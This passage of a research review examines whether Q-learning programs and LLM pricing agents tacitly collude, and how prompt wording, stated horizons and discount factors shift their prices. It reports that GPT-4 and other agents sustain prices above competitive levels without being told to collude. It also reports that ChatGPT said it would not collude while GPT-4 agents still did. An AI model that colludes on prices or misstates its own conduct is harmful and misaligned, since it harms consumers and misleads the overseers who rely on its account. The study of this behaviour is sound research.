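| Easier, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 3% |

People learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and with experience they defected earlier. Theory correctly predicted that they would defect in the last round. It also predicted defection in the first round, but in the easier eight-round games the switch to defection had still not moved back that far by the thirtieth game.

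A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. A common explanation is instead that people can't reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested that explanation by choosing payoffs so that the harder eight-round game and the easier four-round game required the same trust. First-round cooperation was similar in the two games.

### Q-learning

Pricing algorithms gave economists a subject that they could run for millions of periods. Q-learning stores a number for each combination of a situation and a possible price, an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the number for the price it has just charged:

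Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the old situation and s′ the new one, p is the price charged, and π is the profit earned. The maximum is the highest estimate among all prices p′ available next, and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how far new experience shifts the old estimate. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, which is called exploration and typically becomes rarer over time.

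Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, found that Q-learning firms generally produced less than the Nash quantity, even when they had no memory of past output and so could not punish a rival for producing more. They seldom reached full collusion, however. Human quantity setters had tended to produce at least the Nash quantity, so the Cournot game affected the two kinds of agent differently.

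Calvano's group gave each firm in the logit duopoly 15 possible prices and a memory of both firms' last prices, so each program kept 3,375 estimates. In the group's main specification, the two firms captured about 85 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. With three firms the figure was 64 percent, and with four it was 56 percent. When the researchers forced one program to undercut for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Theory associates this pattern of punishment with tacit collusion. Keppo and colleagues note that collusion weakened when all the firms had a lower discount factor, which theory also predicts.

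Changing the learning rule can remove the high prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compared programs that learned only from the price they had charged with programs that also calculated what every other price would have earned. When the programs gave future profits no weight, the first kind could end up near the monopoly price, while the second kind priced competitively. A program that learns only from its own choices may have tried a low price when its rival's price was also low, recorded a poor profit and seldom tried it again. If the rival later raises its price, the program still relies on that old result, even though undercutting would now be profitable. Programs that ignore future profits have no reason to collude, so these high prices resulted from a failure of learning.

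Bichler and colleagues also found that results depended on the algorithm in their market for identical goods. They tested every pairing of seven learning algorithms, none of them Q-learning or an LLM. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. But two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose profit might still prove high, stayed 93 percent of the way from cost to the monopoly price. When both algorithms could calculate what every price would have earned, they settled within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own results typically took about 600,000.

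### Exploration, training time and identical rivals

Critics questioned whether Q-learning programs had learned to collude. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) argues that apparent collusion can come from too little exploration. Calvano's group replied in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023). They accepted that Q-learning sometimes produces high prices where collusion can't be an equilibrium, and examined how the amount and type of exploration determine whether programs learn real strategies of reward and punishment.

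Another objection was training time, because Calvano's programs took about 850,000 periods on average to settle, more than 2,300 years of daily price changes. The usual answer is that a firm can train its program in a simulation first, but the program may then meet a rival it has never trained against. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* and found that collusion consistently broke down when programs left their training environment, and prices returned to the Nash equilibrium level. When they restricted the strategies the programs could learn, collusion survived better because the programs were less closely fitted to one rival.

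Calvano's group found that collusion persisted when firms differed in cost and demand, but such firms can still run the same algorithm. Mixing algorithms tests collusion more severely, and Keppo and colleagues found that Q-learning rivals also weakened collusion by LLMs. Outside the laboratory, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that algorithmic pricing raised margins at German petrol stations only where all local competitors had adopted it. This suggests that the simulations are relevant to real markets, though the researchers could not observe which algorithms the stations used.

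### What carries over to LLM agents

Results from human subjects also depended on the specification, long before LLMs existed. In Fouraker and Siegel's detailed duopolies, average scores on the price-elevation index were 0.76 higher when students set prices than when they set quantities. The change in patience in Keppo and colleagues' LLM experiment moved the index by a similar amount, 0.73, so a change of that size is not evidence that LLMs are unusually erratic.

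The results differ more in four-seller markets, where human behavior would have been a poor guide to both Q-learning programs and LLM agents. None of Huck and colleagues' human groups came close to collusion, while Calvano's four Q-learning programs kept more than half of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, and Lee's four GPT-5 nano agents priced above the monopoly level.

LLMs also start with knowledge that Q-learning programs lack. Keppo and colleagues point out that training text includes textbook accounts of competition and oligopoly. In preliminary tests, their agents came within 5 percent of both the monopoly price and the Nash price. An LLM may therefore find a high price without a long period of trial and error, which makes the objection about training time much weaker. The same knowledge makes an LLM's behaviour harder to interpret, because the model may recognize a standard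 economics experiment and repeat what it learned about it in training.

The wording of the instructions also affects people's choices, but it can't affect a Q-learning program, which receives only numbers. Engel and Rand (2014) found that people cooperated less in a dilemma when they learned that they were competing in a market. LLMs could respond in the same direction, in the opposite direction or much more strongly, and only experiments on LLMs can show which.

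Human subjects and LLM agents are harder to match on experience. People in the prisoner's dilemma studies changed their behaviour over many separate games, whereas an LLM agent usually plays one long run and carries nothing over to the next. The start of an LLM run may therefore be most comparable to a person's first game, where a higher chance of another round had only a small effect on cooperation.

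## Experiments that change only the wording of the prompt

In theory, new wording should change prices only if it changes the profits, the information or the weight agents place on the future, or if it moves patient agents from one equilibrium to another. Fish and colleagues measured how much wording matters in practice by having GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for both firms in the logit duopoly. They ran 21 markets with each of two prompts in December 2023 and January 2024. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the results are averages over the last 50.

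### Two endings to one prompt

Both prompts begin with the same request to maximize the user's long-run profit and advice to explore many pricing strategies. In the profit prompt (P1 in the paper), the researchers repeated the goal and added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting prompt (P2), they suggested trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They also asked the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that no other would earn more.

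Prices ended above the Nash level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was $1.69, or 0.48 on the price-elevation index. Each firm earned $28.62 per period, compared with $22.29 at the Nash price and $33.75 at the joint-profit price. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly level, and the two firms together earned close to the monopoly profit. If wording made no difference, a price gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments. The evidence for a gap in profits is weaker (p < 0.05), which makes sense because profits fall when prices rise above the monopoly level.

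Agents given either prompt already knew that undercutting a competitor typically sells more, so ignorance can't explain the gap in their prices. Fish and colleagues checked this because Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found that Q-learning programs can price very differently once they know that demand falls as the price rises. They created new agents with each prompt and, before showing them any sales, asked whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more. All 20 replies were "yes" with both prompts. A difference in emphasis could still explain the gap. An agent may know that undercutting sells more but give the idea little weight until somebody mentions it, and prices did respond when the researchers implanted sentences about price wars or undercutting in the agents' own plans.

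Fish and colleagues call the phrases "seemingly innocuous", and neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. But the two endings differ in at least four ways: the warning about profitability, the permission to take risks, the remark about undercutting and the advice on when to settle. The experiment cannot show which of these differences affects prices. It also has no duopoly runs with only the shared opening, so it cannot show whether the profit prompt raised prices, the undercutting prompt lowered them, or both.

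### Noise, unequal firms and a newer model

The researchers then varied the market, the pairing of prompts, the goal and the model. Average prices stayed above the Nash level in every variant, but by different amounts.

| Test | What changed | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The appeal of buying nothing varied at random each period | 21 per prompt | Profit prompt still gave higher prices (p < 0.001) |
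| Unequal demand | One firm's quality rose from 2 to 2.75 | 12 per prompt | Better firm charged and earned more; gap between prompts only marginally significant (p < 0.10) |
| Mixed agents | One firm had each prompt | 21 | Firm with the profit prompt charged more and earned less |
| Discounting | Undercutting prompt, with a stated preference for early profit | 12 | Average price $1.685, against $1.689 without it |
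| Newer model | GPT-5.2 with the profit prompt | 21 | Average price $1.79 |

The noise was mild, changing a firm's sales by about 1 percent at the Nash price and by 5 or 6 percent at the joint-profit price. It could not hide a price cut, because the agents could still see each other's prices. The researchers also added a sentence warning the agents that "the same price might earn different profits on different days". The gap between the prompts therefore persists when demand is slightly unpredictable, but this experiment did not test what happens when agents have to guess whether a rival has cheated.

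In the mixed markets, the agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself. Its rival charged even less and earned more. Two firms that word their prompts differently can therefore end up with lower prices than if both used the profit prompt, though both still charge more than the Nash price.

To test discounting, Fish and colleagues replaced the goal of long-run profit with one that still covered many periods but ranked earlier profit above later profit. Prices hardly changed, which they take as further evidence that high prices are robust. But the instruction was weak, because a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit and is still patient enough to sustain the joint-profit price. Keppo and colleagues' impatient agents, which did price at the Nash level, had a stated discount factor of zero.

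The new sentence made the agents' plans 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as they were under the original undercutting prompt. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays down its importance, makes the model focus on the future.

The rerun with GPT-5.2 used only the profit prompt. It still priced above Nash, though its profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's were. The rerun doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would also price above Nash with the undercutting prompt, and a reproduction with another model suggests it might not.

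### When the conclusion changes

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) kept the market, prompts and agent interface but replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model from 2025, again with 21 runs per prompt. With the profit prompt, the average price was above Nash, and 16 of the 21 runs ended above it. With the undercutting prompt, the average was below Nash, and only 6 runs ended above it. A researcher who had tried only one prompt would have reported supracompetitive pricing with the profit prompt and its absence with the undercutting prompt.

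In the one-third of runs that used unscaled dollar amounts, the average price was $1.73 with the profit prompt and $1.40 with the undercutting prompt, or 0.57 and −0.17 on the index. If both firms charge $1.40, each earns about $19 per 100 potential buyers, 15 percent less than at the Nash price. So besides removing any collusion behind the high prices, the undercutting prompt led the agents to give up profit, although profit was still their stated goal.

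Together, the two studies suggest that the nearer a model's usual price is to Nash, the less an experimenter can conclude from a single prompt. With the undercutting prompt, GPT-4's prices were still about halfway from Nash to monopoly. DeepSeek-V3.1 priced lower than GPT-4 with both prompts, so switching from the profit prompt to the undercutting prompt moved its prices from above Nash to below it. The profit prompt produced higher prices than the undercutting prompt for both models, but only GPT-4's prices exceeded Nash with both prompts.

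Garra also tested a neutral change, multiplying all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10, and found no significant difference between the runs (p = 0.39 with the profit prompt and 0.83 with the undercutting prompt). With only seven runs for each combination, the test could have missed a modest effect, but probably not one as large as the effect of the two endings.

### Portuguese, English and encouragement to explore

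Translating the prompt should also be a neutral change. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann wrote the same pricing prompt in English and Portuguese for a duopoly with a Nash price of $6 and a joint-profit-maximizing price of $8. They tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in both languages and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, only in Portuguese. A second version of the prompt added the line "You are encouraged to actively explore your price to obtain more profit". The table gives each firm's median price.

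| Model and language | Original prompt | With encouragement to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | $6.80 and $6.20 | $7.30 and $7.30 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | $7.10 and $7.00 | $8.30 and $8.30 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | $7.49 and $7.36 | $7.01 and $8.90 |

With the original prompt, Gemini's firms averaged about 0.25 on the index in English and 0.53 in Portuguese. The English prices also swung much more widely, and despite pricing above Nash, each firm earned slightly less on average than the $3,200 per period it would have earned at the Nash price.

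These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of language. Neves and Bussmann compared what they call representative runs, which doesn't show how much two runs in the same language would differ. The order also reversed when they used the prompt with the extra line and let the agents exchange messages. Gemini's median prices were then $4.95 and $5.44 in Portuguese, below Nash, and about $6.80 for both firms in English. They describe Portuguese as having the higher prices and profits in that condition too, but the quantities they report fit the low prices. Sabiá-3 never played in English, so its results can't separate the effect of the language from that of the model.

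The line about exploring raised five of the six medians. This is surprising because, in the GPT-4 results, the prompt that encouraged exploration more produced lower prices. The results most likely differ because Fish and colleagues' prompt linked exploration to aggressive pricing and extra sales, while Neves and Bussmann's linked it to extra profit. If so, a finding that encouraging exploration lowers prices would not generalize from one prompt to another.

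### Same payoffs, different stories

In pricing experiments, agents have to discover the demand formula themselves, and patient agents have many possible equilibria. Simple one-shot games avoid both complications. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection, so changing the story while keeping the same payoffs can't move players to a different equilibrium. If a model's choice changes with the story, the model is misjudging the game or weighing something other than its own payoff.

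The largest published effects come from Lorè and Heydari, who had three older models play four games, presented either as a meeting between chief executives or as a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, read the cooperation rates off the published charts and converted them into counts out of 300. By their reconstruction, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 prisoner's dilemmas in the business story and in 296 of 300 in the story about friends. For LLaMa-2, an open model from Meta, the rate rose from 3 to 91 percent, and for GPT-3.5 from 9 to 32 percent. In a game where cooperating is also the best choice for each player alone, GPT-4 cooperated every time in both stories.

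Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues ran no models. They took their counts from charts, so the counts are only as accurate as their reading of those charts, but no plausible reading error could turn 0 into 99 percent. They also shrank every effect by 30 percent as a precaution, so their headline figure, a rise in cooperation of 31 percentage points, corresponds to about 44 points in the reconstructed data. The direction of the effect matches what Engel and Rand found in people. The wording is not quite neutral, since a story about friends who want to compromise comes close to telling the model what to do.

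Cooperation rates from one-shot games don't transfer directly to pricing. GPT-4 never cooperated in the business version of the dilemma, yet it held prices well above the Nash equilibrium level in Fish and colleagues' market, where the prompt was just as businesslike. Their market ran for hundreds of periods and gave the model no payoff table, and either difference could have affected the result.

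Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested the effect of displaying payoffs. They wrote 1,535 high-stakes stories, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, each built on one of six simple games. In the basic version, the story conveys the ranking of the outcomes in words. A second version adds the numerical payoffs to the story, and a third gives only the numbers.

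Adding numbers made 14 models more self-interested on average. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way, the share of equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points. The share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 points. The models differed widely. The share of highest-payoff outcomes fell by 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

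Models chose the equilibrium in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas once the story was removed, whereas both players had cooperated in 47 percent when the prompt contained only the story. Part of that change may be reasonable. A story about autonomous weapons involves people whose losses do not appear in either player's payoff, and a model that gives weight to those losses has a reason to cooperate that disappears with the story. Printing a payoff table is therefore a substantive design choice in pricing studies, even when the table adds nothing to the logic of the game.

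Reordering the options is a clearer example of a neutral change in wording. In games where two players succeed only by picking the same option without talking, Cobben and colleagues found that models matched 85 percent of the time, partly because they favoured the first option listed. Shuffling the options lowered the rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. More advanced models seem less sensitive to this kind of incidental detail, although the GPT-5 models were among the most sensitive to how payoffs were displayed.

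An average across stories can also hide the effect of wording. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, had Llama-3.3-70B write thousands of short prisoner's dilemma stories and presented them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama itself. GPT-4o cooperated in 59 percent of stories set in the real world and 59 percent of those set in an imaginary one. But among stories about allies in fifth-century politics, the imaginary setting lowered its cooperation from 98 to 37 percent, while on some other topics it raised it. The other party's identity affected even the average, with GPT-4o cooperating with allies in 72 percent of stories and with enemies in 44 percent. The stories contained no numbers, so some may have conveyed the payoffs badly.

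*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rewording the prompt left agents' behaviour essentially the same. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Contributing increased the group's total but left the contributor with fewer tokens. The agents also chose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without that power. The researchers rewrote the technical instructions as a "community project initiative" and called contributions investments.

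Llama-3.3-70B's average contribution barely changed, from 18.71 tokens to 18.79, but the model was already giving 94 percent of the maximum, which left the friendlier wording little room to raise it. For o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, the share of decisions to contribute five tokens or fewer fell from 69.3 to 45.7 percent. That drop is larger than the change from any of the six alterations Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made to the game itself, such as raising the multiplier to 2.5 or making punishment more expensive. Each variant ran only once per model, so chance may account for some of the drop. Llama still clearly cooperated far more than o1-mini under the new wording. A change of wording can therefore undermine a finding about how much a model cooperates without affecting a finding about which model cooperates more.

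### Prompts that forbid collusion or ask for cooperation

Some wording changes are meant to influence the outcome, so their effects are not evidence that agents are fragile. For example, an agent that ignored a warning about collusion would be more worrying than one that changed its behavior in response.

Garra tested such a warning with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding "This market is monitored by an antitrust regulator" and saying that sustained high prices might bring penalties. With the profit prompt, the average index fell from 0.57 to 0.24, but six of seven runs still ended above Nash. With the undercutting prompt, the index rose from −0.17 to −0.04. The warning moved prices closer to Nash under both prompts, which is hard to explain as fear of a penalty for high prices. The remaining gap of 0.29 between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant, but with seven runs per prompt, it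 may well have been real.

Garra also reports that the warning reduced the number of sentences about price wars in the agents' plans from 1,610 to 503. But the first count seems to come from all 42 original runs and the second from only 14, or about 38 and 36 sentences per run. If so, the warning lowered prices without making the agents write much less about price wars.

No penalty followed the warning, so agents that watched their profits had no reason to keep believing it. In a separate treatment, Garra left the prompt unchanged and subtracted an expected penalty from the profits of firms that kept prices high. The agents saw only the reduced profits, not the rule. The index with the profit prompt fell to 0.08, with three of seven runs above Nash. In this small sample, reducing the payoffs worked better than warning of a penalty in the prompt.

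Asking a model about its intentions is no substitute for either measure. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion when helping to set prices, and it replied that it would not. Yet the GPT-4 agents in their markets priced above the Nash equilibrium price without being instructed to collude.

None of these pricing studies included an instruction for sellers to cooperate with each other, so they don't measure how much an explicit request would add to the effect of the profit prompt. The closest evidence comes from Cobben and colleagues' simple games. When they added a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff rose by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62 percent. In Chicken, however, binding contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 38 percent,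 and exchanging messages raised it to 26 percent, because models often drove straight when they learned that the other side would swerve.

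## Experiments that change the horizon and the agents' patience

Adding a sentence to the prompt can also change the game itself, by changing how long the agents expect to compete or how much weight they put on later profit. These experiments are hard to compare because researchers use "horizon" for several different settings.

### What "horizon" can mean

Papers may use "horizon" for any of four design choices. Suppose a market runs for 300 periods. In the prompt, the researcher describes the number of periods as unknown and asks the agents to give next period's profit a weight of 0.95, and later averages prices over the last 50 periods. Unravelling depends only on the ending that the agents expect. The run length determines how much experience they gather, the discount factor sets the weight on later profit, and the averaging window doesn't affect the agents.

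Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, capped every game at ten periods and changed only what the prompt said about the game's length. One version called the number of periods unknown, and another gave it as exactly ten. In each period, two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting. Four models, including GPT-5 and versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, each played 20 games of each version. An attack ended 65 percent of the games with an unknown length and all 80 games with an announced length.

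The announcement clearly made attacks more likely, but this measure exaggerates how aggressive the agents became. A single attack by either side counts as conflict, so two agents that each attacked with a probability of 20 percent per period would reach conflict in 99 percent of ten-period games. The agents also stayed peaceful for 1.7 periods on average, although theory predicts an attack in the first period when both agents know which period is last.

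The averaging window can hide what happens at the end of a run. If two firms held the joint-profit price for 299 periods and dropped to the Nash price in period 300, their average index over the last 50 periods would be 0.98, even though the index in period 300 would be 0. A window that starts too early includes the agents' early experiments with prices. In one of Keppo and colleagues' markets, a seller opened at $5.00 and took about 75 periods to settle near $1.79.

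### Patient and impatient sellers

Keppo and colleagues varied the discount factor and did not tell the sellers when a run would end. Both sellers used the DeepSeek model in the usual logit duopoly and could see both firms' prices and their own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods. Each seller was told to maximize discounted profit, with a discount factor of 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a myopic one. A run ended once the two prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. Each pairing had ten runs. The researchers later repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, using five runs per pairing.

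| Pair | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek index | GPT-5-mini price | GPT-5-mini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | $1.80 | 0.73 | $2.31 | 1.86 |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 0.32 | $2.00 | 1.16 |
| Two myopic sellers | $1.47 | 0.00 | $1.05 | −0.94 |

The DeepSeek prices were 22, 10 and about 0 percent above the Nash price. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, since the standard deviation across runs of the same pairing was at most three cents.

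It is less certain that the prices would have lasted. The patient pairs met the stopping rule after 195 periods on average, and the mixed pairs after 141. The rule compares the two sellers' prices with each other, not with their own earlier prices, so a pair whose prices drifted slowly in the same direction would also count as settled. Friedman and colleagues' human subjects changed course only after about 100 periods, so it would be useful to run some of these markets for longer.

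Keppo and colleagues' model predicts Nash prices for the mixed pairs, but these pairs charged more, with an average index of 0.32. In the model, sellers either share a price above Nash or return to Nash, and a seller that ignores the future always gains by undercutting a shared price.

This result is consistent with theory if the two sellers can charge different prices. Suppose the patient seller holds its price at $1.65. The myopic seller then maximizes its current profit by charging about $1.55, which is above the Nash price because its rival's price is high. The patient seller earns about $23.70 per 100 potential buyers, compared with $22.30 at the Nash price, so it has a reason to hold its price if a cut would send both sellers back to Nash. An average price of $1.60 can therefore last even when one seller cares only about the present. In the mixed run that Keppo and colleagues describe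 in detail, the patient seller settled at $1.65 and the myopic one at $1.60. The 10 percent elevation may therefore reflect a stable arrangement between a leader and a follower rather than a cartel that partly broke down.

### Does a stated discount factor make an agent patient?

Keppo and colleagues treat the discount factor as an objective that a firm writes into its prompt, and they say that their experiments do not identify how the model arrives at its prices. The experiments are enough to predict what might happen if firms wrote such prompts, but not to determine whether the agents are being strategic or merely following an instruction. A strategic agent would expect its rival to respond to a price cut and would weigh the later loss against the immediate gain. An agent could also have learned from its training text to associate talk of the long run with restraint and talk of the short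 run with undercutting. In both cases, patient pairs would charge more than myopic pairs.

The GPT-5-mini sellers don't seem to have calculated their prices carefully. When sellers care only about the current period, theory allows a single price, $1.47. The myopic pairs instead charged $1.05, five cents above cost, and earned about $2.30 per 100 potential buyers. Either seller could have earned about $7.90 in the same period by raising its price to $1.33. The patient pairs made the opposite mistake. They charged so far above the price that maximizes joint profit that each seller earned about $23.90, barely more than in the Nash equilibrium. The ranking of the three pairings does match the DeepSeek results, as Keppo and colleagues say. But the size of the price swings suggests that GPT-5-mini treated the discount factor as a cue to price very high or very low. The agents also didn't know the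 demand formula, so poor search could have contributed.

Another GPT-5-mini test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers told patient pairs to avoid collusion, the average price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, almost exactly what myopic pairs charged without that instruction. The market and the discount factor did not change, so an instruction alone can lower prices about as much as reducing the agents' stated patience.

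DeepSeek's written explanations don't settle the question. One patient seller wrote that its discount factor "stresses future gains without engaging in a ruinous price war". The seller linked the discount factor to avoiding price wars but didn't compare the gain from undercutting with the profit it would lose to retaliation.

Intermediate discount factors would provide a better test. In the logit duopoly, the joint-profit price becomes sustainable at a discount factor of about 0.39. Above that level, theory gives no particular reason for prices to keep rising, but a model that only associates larger numbers with higher prices might keep raising prices as the discount factor increases to 0.95. Keppo and colleagues write that prices rise with the stated discount factor, but they tabulate results only for 0 and 0.95.

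Another useful control would be a seller with no rivals. Once it knows how buyers respond, its best price is the same every period, so its discount factor shouldn't matter. Keppo and colleagues ran a lone DeepSeek seller with a discount factor of 0.95, and it settled at $1.82, within 1 percent of its most profitable price. If a lone seller with a discount factor of 0 charged much less, the lower discount factor must be reducing prices for reasons unrelated to competition.

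### One round, many rounds or no stated number

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) varied the period over which agents should maximize profit and gave them no discount factor. The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro and played two games, a Cournot game and one in which bidders shared a resource in proportion to their bids. Agents could raise their joint profit by producing less in the first game and bidding less in the second. The prompts contained the profit formula, so the agents didn't need to discover it by trial and error.

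When prompted to seek the highest profit "for THIS round only", the agents chose their best reply each round, and play converged to the Nash equilibrium. When prompted to seek the highest total profit over a stated number of rounds, they changed their actions slowly and explored little, so the outcome depended on where they started. When the prompt omitted the number of rounds, the agents seemed to mix short-term and long-term play at random, and their behaviour became unstable and depended heavily on the model.

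The instability is a concern for pricing research, where prompts often don't say when the interaction ends. But Yao and colleagues don't report the number of runs or measure the instability, so the evidence for it is weak. The result for the one-round objective is also weak evidence of strategic reasoning, since that prompt directly tells the agents not to consider future rounds.

Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when the prompt covers many rounds and presents a game in which everyone can gain. Yet under the plain many-round prompt the agents adjusted slowly, and they cooperated when the prompt explained how. In the bidding game, the prompt explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, their shares would stay the same and their costs would fall. It advised agents to signal with a very low bid, match a rival that bid low, and punish one that exploited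 them. Over three successive trials of ten rounds each, the agents approached the outcome with the highest total profit. The experiment shows that Gemini can carry out a collusive plan it is given, but does not show that it would devise one itself.

A ten-round Cournot example provides more useful evidence about how agents behave near the end of a game. In the Nash equilibrium, each of the two firms produces 5 units and earns 25, but each would earn about 28 if both produced 3.75. The agents reached 3.75 by round 5. One raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in round 10 an agent produced 5.25, the best reply to 4.5. Cooperation broke down only near the end, much as it did among the people in Embrey and colleagues' experiments.

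### Known and random endings in other games

A random ending can test patience without a stated discount factor, because the chance of another round serves as one. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's comparison of random and known endings in the prisoner's dilemma, using six models from 2024 and early 2025. The prompt told each model that it was an undergraduate at UCLA, to match the original setting. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices. The last two columns are simple averages of the individual models' rates.

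| Ending described in the prompt | People | All six models | Two Claude models | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of another round | 9 | 33 | 81 | 9 |
| 1 in 2 chance of another round | 27 | 38 | 83 | 20 |
| 3 in 4 chance of another round | 38 | 38 | 82 | 14 |
| Exactly 1 round | 10 | 16 | 31 | 9 |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10 | 21 | 31 | 16 |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21 | 24 | 36 | 18 |

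A game with no chance of another round is the same as a one-round game. People cooperated at almost the same rate in both, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a zero chance of another round. Zheng and colleagues infer that models respond to the mention of future rounds but not to how likely those rounds are.

This conclusion is too broad, because the two Claude models account for nearly all of the difference between the two equivalent one-round games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always cooperated when the chance of another round was zero, but only 37.5 percent of the time when the prompt announced a single round. The other four models averaged about 9 percent cooperation in both versions. Their cooperation rose when the chance of another round went from zero to one in two, then fell when it reached three in four. The Claude gap is far too large to dismiss, but small differences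 mean little because each model made at most 32 decisions in each one-round version.

For pricing experiments, this means a discount factor of zero may not be equivalent in practice to a one-period game, because the prompt still mentions the future. It also lends some support to Fish and colleagues' guess that any mention of the future makes at least some models focus on it.

Newer models also differ in how they respond to a known last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in ten-round games whose prompts gave the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and stayed above 54 percent through round 9, but never cooperated in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time at first and 57 percent of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than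 3 percent of the time in every round.

Gemini's sudden drop is hard to explain except by the known ending. Claude's gradual decline is more ambiguous, because Claude may have been retaliating against the opponents that were designed to defect. The effect of the ending on GPT-5 Nano is unknown, because the model hardly cooperated at any point and Affonso did not compare these games with games of unknown length. A pricing study that announced its last period might therefore find that collusion collapses in that period with one model and changes little with another.

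Some smaller models don't react to the last round at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested the open-weight Qwen 2.5 family in a public goods game. Like Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents, the players decided each round how many of their 20 tokens to put into a common pot, but they played in groups of four.

The largest instruction-tuned model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens per round when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed length. Smaller models contributed about the same in both versions. But when the prompt identified the final round, even the 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the temperature settings. Teo concludes that the model recalls a typical response to a long or short game rather than reasoning backwards from the end.

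This matters for the patience experiment because Keppo and colleagues' main agents were built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained further in reasoning. If that training didn't change how the model handles the future, their agents may also have been responding to the general idea of a long or short game. Affonso found that some larger models take account of the last round, so Teo's conclusion may not apply to them.

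*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) also found little sign of planning, in prediction markets. Three traders with private clues took turns trading a security that paid either 1 or 0. The markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, and the traders were told to maximize either their immediate profit or their total profit over all the rounds in which they would trade. Across 1,772 markets, neither the length nor the objective had a detectable effect on the final price's accuracy. Theory predicts no effect here, so this result alone doesn't show that the traders ignored their instructions.

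The traders' public messages are more informative, because a trader who plans ahead has a reason to hide its clue until its last turn. Asking traders to consider future profit didn't change how much they revealed. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market lasted nine rounds, and Galanis interprets this as acting as if the game were about to end. The fixed order of turns could also explain the pattern, since those rounds were always the third trader's turns. But the first two traders didn't reveal more on their own last turns, when honesty wouldn't have reduced their profit, which supports the view that they weren't planning ahead.

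### When the players never learned the horizon

An announced ending can affect agents only if the announcement appears in the prompt. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) report that their earlier paper described the ending incorrectly. Seven models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and exchanged messages before each round. According to the first version of the paper, each game ended at random between rounds 7 and 15, and the players knew the upper limit. In theory, a known limit unravels cooperation just as a known last round does, so by that description the models' frequent cooperation was a clear departure from equilibrium.

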